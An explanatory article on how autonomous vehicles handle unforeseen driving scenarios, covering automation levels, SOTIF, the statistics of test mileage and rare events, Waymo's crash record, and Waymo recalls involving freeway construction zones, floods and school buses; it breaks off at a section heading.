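# Autonomous vehicles in unforeseen driving scenarios, and whether generative models can handle them safely

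## What counts as an unforeseen driving scenario?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software can drive without a human at the controls. Such vehicles cope well with ordinary traffic, but they also meet situations their developers did not anticipate. In a well-known example from Mountain View, California, a test car from Google's self-driving project (now Waymo) came upon an elderly woman in a motorised wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom.

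Accounts of what the car did next differ. Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, reported that it stopped and would not go further, and that researchers had to take the wheel when a car got stuck in this way. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive, said at an industry conference covered by WardsAuto that the car waited for the road to clear and then drove on by itself, although nobody had written code for such a scene. In both accounts, the car held back and hit nobody. They disagree about whether it could finish the trip without help, which a driverless car carrying passengers must also be able to do.

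Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) describes a general rule that the team used instead of a specific rule for ducks. If the car cannot tell what an object is or how it will behave, it slows down to gather more information. It sorts moving objects into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians to predict their motion, and stops when in doubt. This approach covers many unusual situations without needing a separate rule for each. It fails when stopping is itself dangerous or when the software should be uncertain but isn't.

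### Who is driving, and where

Engineers describe driving automation in levels from 0 (none) to 5. According to the short descriptions accompanying SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. A Level 3 system drives by itself under defined conditions, but a human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system also drives by itself under defined conditions, but needs no human driver to reduce the risk when something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would drive in all conditions in which humans can. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation*, uses Waymo's cars as the familiar example of Level 4. A level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, since one car can offer several features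 at different levels.

The level of automation determines who has to deal with a surprise. At Level 2, the driver does. At Level 3, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the human, who then takes over. At Level 4, the passengers may be asleep or the car may be empty, so unforeseen scenarios are the most serious problem there.

The 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy*, which the 2026 edition replaced, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task at Level 3 or above. It defines the system's operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which its developers designed it to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day. One of the document's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

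When a Level 4 ADS leaves its ODD, or a failure prevents it from driving reliably, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop on a shoulder, at a depot, or even in its current lane. In remote assistance, a human elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless car in a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS still steers and brakes. If the human steers and brakes in real time, SAE International calls it remote driving, which does not count as automation.

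### From sensors to a trajectory

An ADS drives by repeating a sequence of steps, each of which relies on the one before. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect data about the surroundings, while satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the car. Perception software turns the data into a description of the scene, including objects such as a cyclist or a parked van. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will go. The planner then chooses a trajectory, meaning the path and speed for the next few seconds.

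In a modular system these steps are separate components, and engineers decide what information passes from one to the next. An end-to-end system replaces most or all of them with one learned model that maps sensor data directly to driving outputs. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) call modular pipelines "brittle" in their survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*. The duck scenario helps to show why, if we suppose that perception can pass on only boxes labelled vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. The wheelchair turning rough figures of eight has to be given one of those labels, and the duck may be left out altogether. The planner then never receives the information that the woman is chasing the duck, which would explain her movements.

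An end-to-end model does not have that bottleneck, but it also has no intermediate list of objects, so engineers cannot easily tell whether a mistake began in perception or in planning.

### Four things that people call edge cases

An edge case is a rare situation that a system must handle, even though its makers may not have built or tested it for that situation. The long tail is the large set of such situations, which are rare individually but not when taken together. People apply both terms to four different things, and a remedy for one often does not help with another.

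An event is rare if it seldom happens on the road. A tyre blow-out is rare for any given car, but every engineer expects one eventually, and SAE International routinely uses it as an example of a failure.

Developers decide what lies outside a vehicle's ODD, so an event outside it can still be foreseen, as nightfall is for the vehicle on the military base. The boundary can be blurred in practice. SAE International describes a highway feature that requires visible lane markings but can use its map and the car ahead to get through a short stretch of faded ones. If the markings stay faded for longer, it has to ask the human to take over. Many unforeseen events also happen well inside the ODD. The taxonomy's two examples of remote assistance are an unannounced construction site within the ODD and an object that looks too big to drive over, which a human recognises through the cameras as an empty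 bag.

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the data a model was trained on. At a workshop described by Ballon (2024) in *Coming To A Car, Robot And A Drone Near You*, Michael Warren of the research laboratory HRL gave the example of a car that learned to drive in the fog and hills of San Francisco and might do worse in a flatter city with snow. An input can therefore be out-of-distribution for a model even when it is common and familiar to people, as snow is.

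Finally, some events are unforeseen because no developer thought of them. Such events can quickly become common. Waymo's 2015 text mentions a new fad for electric skateboards that split lanes between cars, which a developer listing road users a few years earlier would probably have left out. A computer may also not detect anything unusual in such an event, since every object in it may have appeared in the training data thousands of times.

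An unforeseen scenario is a situation, or a combination of familiar elements, that the developers did not anticipate, even if it occurs often or appears in the training data.

The words about combination are important because familiar things can combine into an unforeseen scenario. Every part of the duck scene is familiar, as is every part of a scene where a cyclist rides the wrong way along a bike lane or emergency crews wave a whole freeway's traffic off at an exit. Johnson cites a simpler example from a study by the consultancy KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research. When a ball rolls out between parked cars, a human driver expects a child to follow, and the study concluded that engineers would struggle to give software the same expectation. Balls and children are both ordinary, but the danger comes from the connection between them, and the car should brake while only the ball is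 in view.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts that make them up, so no list of test cases will cover them all. But a model that has learned what balls, ducks and children generally do might work out the right response to a combination it has never encountered.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

Safety engineers sort scenarios more formally, using a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, which engineers usually call SOTIF, covers dangers that arise when a car's software works exactly as its makers built it but misreads the street. A car can be dangerous in this way even if it has none of the electronic and software malfunctions covered by an older standard, ISO 26262. SOTIF calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional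 insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification or shortfalls in performance.

ISO's 2021 draft of the same standard gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. According to the draft, such a gap may be known or unknown at any point in the system's life. The gap leads to hazardous behaviour only when the car meets a triggering condition, which in this example is an uncommon sign.

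SOTIF divides the scenarios within the operational design domain (ODD) into four areas, based on whether engineers know of a scenario and whether it can lead the system to behave hazardously (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*).

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

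The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3, and much of the work on Area 3 consists of moving scenarios out of it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how to do this in simulation. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit in a generated layout, that layout counts as an Area 3 discovery. Once the engineers know about it, they can treat it as an Area 2 scenario, and it moves to Area 1 after they reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

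Developers cannot address undiscovered scenarios one by one in this way. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard instead requires developers to show that the remaining risk meets criteria set in advance, and to keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

The duck encounter seems to belong in Area 4, because the scenario was unknown beforehand and the car held back and hurt nobody. If the car had made the same stop on a fast road with a lorry close behind, Area 3 would be the better label. The classification therefore depends on the system and the location as well as on what the car encounters, and developers can classify an unknown scenario only after it has happened.

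Unforeseen scenarios are a safety problem because of Area 3, but a car cannot determine in advance whether an odd scene belongs to Area 3 or Area 4. Any method that makes the car react to odd scenes will therefore also make it react in many where ordinary driving would have been safe, causing needless stops that affect passengers and other road users.

### The proposal, and who disputes it

A generative model learns the patterns in its training data and produces new material with similar properties, such as text, images, video or, in driving, trajectories. A vision-language model (VLM) is a generative model that takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output driving actions or a trajectory as well. Developers train the underlying models on huge amounts of web material, including a lot about ducks, brooms and roadworks that logs of ordinary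 driving would not include.

The proposal is to let a generative model interpret an unfamiliar scene and choose the response while the car is moving. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California described a simple version to Ballon. Engineers would feed the relevant variables into a large language model, which would act as the car's "brain" and issue instructions as it drives, such as to go three feet straight and then turn left. Jain also described using generative models to make synthetic data for training the car beforehand, because for driving "there is no internet to scrape". Engineers have a chance to catch errors in synthetic data before they affect a car on the road, whereas a car may act on a bad instruction from an onboard model within seconds.

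Makers of reasoning models expect them to generalise. Axios' *Generative AI could power the next wave of self-driving cars* reported in 2024 on companies, including the Canadian truck developer Waabi and the British start-up Wayve, that aim to teach a virtual driver to reason like a human so that it can decide safely even in novel situations. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that models with world knowledge from pre-training offer a way past the modular pipeline. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's chief executive, told Axios that her system is "provably safe" because people can interpret and trace its decisions. That claim seems too strong, because tracing a wrong decision helps engineers fix it but doesn't stop the car from making it in the first place.

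Operators of driverless fleets are more inclined to use the model's knowledge but limit its control over the vehicle. They would combine it with separate checks, such as a safety checker, an on-board component that can veto or replace a proposed trajectory. Winter, Vivekanandan and colleagues (2025) offer some support for mixed designs in *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, which shares its main title with the survey by Wang and colleagues but is a separate review. They credit hybrids of conventional and generative methods with better adaptability and robustness, but also count safety, interpretability and real-time operation among the field's core challenges.

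Many safety engineers doubt that anyone can verify the safety of learned driving behaviour. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Axios that developers can train learning-based vehicles more quickly, but he worried that the vehicles' black-box behaviour makes their safety harder to validate. He argued that even a billion miles in simulation would not settle the matter, because the simulation might lack the edge cases that cause crashes on real roads. Even if a model could respond sensibly to nearly every unexpected obstacle, its makers might have no way to demonstrate that before they let it carry passengers.

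## Why can testing not remove rare situations?

A developer can drive a test fleet until something goes wrong, fix the fault and resume testing. This finds common problems quickly but works badly for rare ones. A clean test record is weak evidence about events too rare to be expected during the test. There may also be so many kinds of rare event that fixing the ones a fleet has encountered hardly changes the risk from the others.

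### How many miles without a failure are enough?

Suppose that a fleet fails p times per mile on average, that every mile carries the same risk, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than p, engineers need a run so long that a fleet with rate p would have only a 1 − C chance of completing it cleanly. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

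n = −ln(1 − C) / p

By the "rule of three", if a vehicle drives n miles without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 3 is −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996, rounded up. A million miles without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of three failures per million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to road deaths. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet had no higher a death rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation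 for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles.

The 275 million miles are a minimum. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more miles, unless the fleet is much safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a fleet had 20% fewer deaths per mile, 11 billion miles of driving would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

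*Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 engineering paper, criticised mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the Gaussian distribution, which it found inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, since about a hundred deaths would occur over that distance. It matters more for a fleet far safer than human drivers, where the comparison might rest on two or three deaths.

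*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for system safety engineers, raises a different objection. It argues that nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. That seems right, and strong prior evidence could reduce the mileage needed. But much of that evidence comes from closed courses and simulation, and *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) warns that both test only "things you have thought of".

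### The heavy tail

Developers also drive to find and fix faults. Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that how much this helps depends on how many kinds of fault there are, which cannot be worked out from the overall failure rate.

His 2018 slides give the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise about once every million miles, and whose developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common types of surprise, each turns up about ten times during testing and, with luck, engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each turns up about once every 100 billion miles. Testing then uncovers about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

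Suppose N types of surprise are equally common, together occur once per million miles on average, and are each fixed by engineers the first time they appear. The chance that a given type has not appeared after m million miles is e^(−m/N), which is also the average share of the original risk that remains. After 50 million miles, the results are as follows.

| | 10 types | 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
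| Each type appears once every | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Types found and fixed, on average | 9.9 | 50 |
| Risk remaining | e^(−5), or 0.7% | e^(−0.005), or 99.5% |
| Average surprises per million miles afterwards | 0.007 | 0.995 |

With 10,000 types of rare situation, the engineers make five times as many repairs but barely reduce the risk. They would need 6.9 billion miles of testing to halve it.

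The example assumes that the types occur independently, do equal harm and stay the same over time. It also assumes that engineers notice every surprise and that every fix works without causing new faults. These last two assumptions make testing look more effective than it is. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining sometimes fails, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

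The least realistic assumption is that all surprises are equally frequent. On real roads some are much more common than others, so developers encounter and fix those first. The fleet's failure rate drops quickly and then levels off, so a developer who extrapolates from the early progress will be too optimistic.

Nobody knows exactly how heavy the tail is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides, but he now writes that edge cases are infinite for practical purposes, because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian about to cross or a construction worker holding traffic, and only the worker requires the car to stay stopped until the sign turns. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also says that finding every edge case on the road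 is impossible, and gives this as a reason to use simulation.

The argument is strongest against fixing surprises one at a time. If each improvement dealt with a thousand related types, ten improvements could cover 10,000 types. In the abstract of his *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. A generative model with broad knowledge is attractive for the same reason, provided that its own mistakes do not form another long tail.

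### Estimating how much is still missing

A developer can estimate how often its cars will meet new types of surprise, even though it cannot count those types. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is roughly the number of types logged exactly once divided by the total number of logged surprises. If a fleet has logged 1,000 surprises and 300 are of types it has seen only once, the chance is about 30%.

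We can see why by removing one entry from the log at random and treating it as the next surprise. It is new compared with the other 999 entries only if it is a singleton, as 300 of the 1,000 entries are.

In the ten-type example, a log of 50 surprises would usually contain no singletons, which suggests that almost nothing is missing. With 10,000 types, nearly all 50 entries would be singletons, so the log can distinguish between two fleets with the same number of surprises per mile.

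The estimate works only if engineers keep logging a type of situation after they have fixed the car's response to it. If they recorded only failures and every fix worked, each type would appear once and the estimate would always be 100%. The result also depends on how finely they divide the types. An engineer who files "wheelchair user chasing a duck" separately from "pedestrian moving erratically" will get more types that appear only once. The 30% is a share of surprises and does not measure harm, since a type that the fleet has never met could be harmless or could kill someone.

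### What the largest fleet's record shows

Driverless cars may still be safe even though testing cannot remove rare situations. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

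Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for surface streets, not freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them go unreported. It counts every crash in which one of its moving cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

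The crash counts below are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The 95% intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
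| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences of this size. The main uncertainty is whether the human benchmark is fair, and here an outside check helps.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers in the same areas. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read the accounts of Waymo's crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Based on the 64 crashes that qualified, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

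The two methods give similar overall reductions in injury crashes, although their underlying rates differ. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. Waymo's own rate is 0.67 in its analysis and 0.28 in the IIHS study, which covers an earlier period and excludes minor crashes. The results differ more in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS rates imply about 76% fewer. The reduction in crashes of all kinds there was only 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

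### What the critics dispute

In January 2026, before the IIHS study appeared, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open and that there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The claim that the question is open is now hard to defend for injuries in the places where Waymo has driven most. In response to the policy argument, Waymo says cities can have both driverless cars and safer streets.

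Other critics accept the numbers but question the comparison. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Streetsblog USA called this standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues also caution that having fewer crashes than people does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but does not exclude impaired or distracted drivers.

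Empty cars also introduce a bias, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved cars with no occupants. Of these, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, fell by about as much as injuries. Given the airbag figures, empty cars probably don't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

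These totals leave out some harm. Waymo counts a crash if a robotaxi stops suddenly and another driver hits it, but not if two other vehicles collide while avoiding the robotaxi without touching it, because police data would not list the robotaxi as a crashed vehicle. The totals also exclude cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation of hundreds of such disruptions, close calls and other incidents, which Waymo described as a tiny fraction of its rides.

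Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a net reduction in harm as only the starting point for deciding whether a car is safe enough. Waymo partly agrees, saying that its crash comparison does not establish what level of safety is acceptable.

### Why a good average leaves gaps

Waymo argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they failed at many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is a good argument, because its crash totals include crashes in situations nobody anticipated, and so limit how much crash harm per mile the long tail can be causing on the streets where its cars drive. The heavy-tail argument is compatible with a low level of harm. If it is right, more driving and fixing will reduce the remaining harm slowly, and a larger fleet will meet more surprises in total. By June 2026, Waymo (2026) was driving more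 than 4 million miles a week, enough to meet a situation that arises once every million miles about four times a week.

The average is much weaker evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but only about 1.1 would be expected at the human rate in their data. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses a national rate for all roads.

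Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths as well, if Waymo's crashes resemble those of human drivers. Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, support this. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans caused all of these crashes, so the simulations cannot reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make. The cars also share software, so a flood or power cut could cause many of them to fail together. The formula assumes that failures are independent, so a long period without failures is less reassuring than it suggests.

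A new city raises a similar problem. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, enough to show that it had fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers there. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute said that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. Waymo also had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but this was weak evidence because human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.2. By June the expected number had risen to about 1.9, and a fleet that crashed at the average human rate would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

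Early results can also make autonomous vehicles look more dangerous than they are. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the company was deploying cars in 15 US cities by August, while its published comparison covered five areas. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate comparable rates, and Waymo's results do not show how safe their cars are.

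Road type and weather matter for the same reason. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also noted that it relies on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway service in several areas in May 2026 while it reconsidered how its cars handle construction zones. Even 271 million miles on city streets might not show whether a fleet can handle a closed lane at 65 miles per hour.

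New software poses the same difficulty even on familiar streets. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for measuring the whole programme, but a new release may remove old faults and add others. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a release would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than people. Waymo's fleet could drive that in under four weeks. Showing that the release is no worse than Waymo's own record of about one such crash per 90 million miles would take around 270 million miles without one, or more than a year of driving. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety review to decide whether to approve a release, and later checks those decisions against the crash record.

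## What have driverless fleets got wrong in unusual situations?

Crash totals leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as a driverless car entering a closed construction zone without hitting anything. The best public accounts of these mistakes come from safety recalls. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, US rules require it to send NHTSA a "Part 573" report describing the defect, how the company learned of it and the planned remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where it drives, so the cars rarely go back to a workshop.

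Five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 concern unusual situations.

| Situation | Filed | Systems affected | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | New software, already installed |
| Flooded higher-speed roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | New software |
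| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| Officers directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | New software, already installed |

Waymo wrote these reports, so the causes given are its own explanations. The reports are still useful because they often separate what the car detected from what it did next.

### Construction zones on freeways

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five similar incidents followed on April 19. Road crews had planned the closures in advance, but the cars did not recognise the signs, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes to help the cars detect and respond to closures.

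A month later, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a freeway closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the ADS gave priority to other hazards, a car could detect every cone and still drive between them. Waymo did not name these hazards, but one example would be a vehicle merging from the side, since driving through a gap in the cones might seem the safest way to avoid it.

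Elliot Slade, a passenger riding from San Mateo to San Francisco, described a similar event to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). He said the car sped up when there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. Police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. On June 8, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 fifth-generation systems able to drive on freeways without a human, because they might enter construction zones. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona since early April.

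The new software addressed both causes that Waymo had given. It recognized construction zones better and gave them a higher priority relative to other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which can limit the danger if the first two changes fail. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

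### Back into closed lanes

By the autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. The company's next filing, 26E086, lists eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026), on November 9 according to Rivers.

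Those are probably the three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the event to November 5. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday, November 17, places it in the previous week, which fits November 9 better. If the later date is right, the best-known of the autumn failures happened after both the June recall and the November software update.

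The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on November 11 in an order made public on November 17. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both Waymo's driverless deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited repeated incursions into active work zones, which continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events.

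The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance and would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

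On November 19 it filed the new recall for its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, including the sixth-generation systems that the June recall had not covered. It had not finished a remedy, so its interim measure was to stop all freeway driving.

Waymo has responded to the criticism by saying that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is relevant because a car that has misread a closure may still detect a worker and brake. But 11 incursions are too few to establish that such events are safe. If each had the same independent chance of a collision, 11 without a collision would be consistent with a chance as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The three on November 9 were hardly independent, which weakens the evidence further. Road workers also rely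 on a closed lane being empty and may step into it without looking.

Waymo also told Potter that the episodes were largely isolated. There were eleven in 40 days, or about two a week, so they happened regularly across the fleet, though rarely to any one car.

### The police traffic break

The DMV's order also cited an encounter on Interstate 280 in San Francisco the day after the Burlingame event, when California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, also known as a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can remove debris or clear a crash.

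The Waymo car tried to overtake, and Rivers reports that it moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. If it had got past, it would have entered a stretch of freeway that people on foot might have thought was empty.

In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly from side to side. A driverless car's sensors can easily detect this, but a planner that treats the patrol car as just a slow vehicle will look for a way around it, such as the empty shoulder. The planner needs to interpret the weaving as a signal to everyone behind. Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because he could guess what the officer wanted.

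The June recall remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway may not have met that condition. If so, Waymo's software already had the right behaviour but limited it too narrowly to the setting where the earlier failures occurred.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to floodwater too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

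Waymo's general rule of slowing down when in doubt works if the doubt clears up as the car gets closer, or if the worst outcome is a gentle collision. But a car that drives slowly into deep water can still lose control. In this case, the car had already detected the one fact it needed in order to stop.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the cars' response to a flood to be corrected later. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 systems. NHTSA replied that the company still had to describe a final remedy.

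An operator can change the rules for thousands of cars within hours, which no authority can do with human drivers. But rule changes meant for floods depend on predicting where floods will occur, and a weather forecast would not include a burst water main on a dry day.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until children have finished getting on or off. Waymo's cars had software for this, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out.

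In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between two individually reasonable functions. The ADS has features that stop it from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem before a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the ADS sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

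Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. In October, engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. The company installed a fix between November 5 and November 17, and in December it recalled 3,067 systems. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The fix told the ADS not to prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, but it evidently did not end the problem. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy has worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

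That proportion is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period since then includes roughly nine months of school. If the fix had cut the rate of incidents by two-thirds, most of them would still have come afterwards, even if the fleet had not grown. The later incidents may also have other causes, but they show that cars kept passing stopped buses for a year after Waymo had identified the situation, explained it and changed the software.

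### An officer hidden from view

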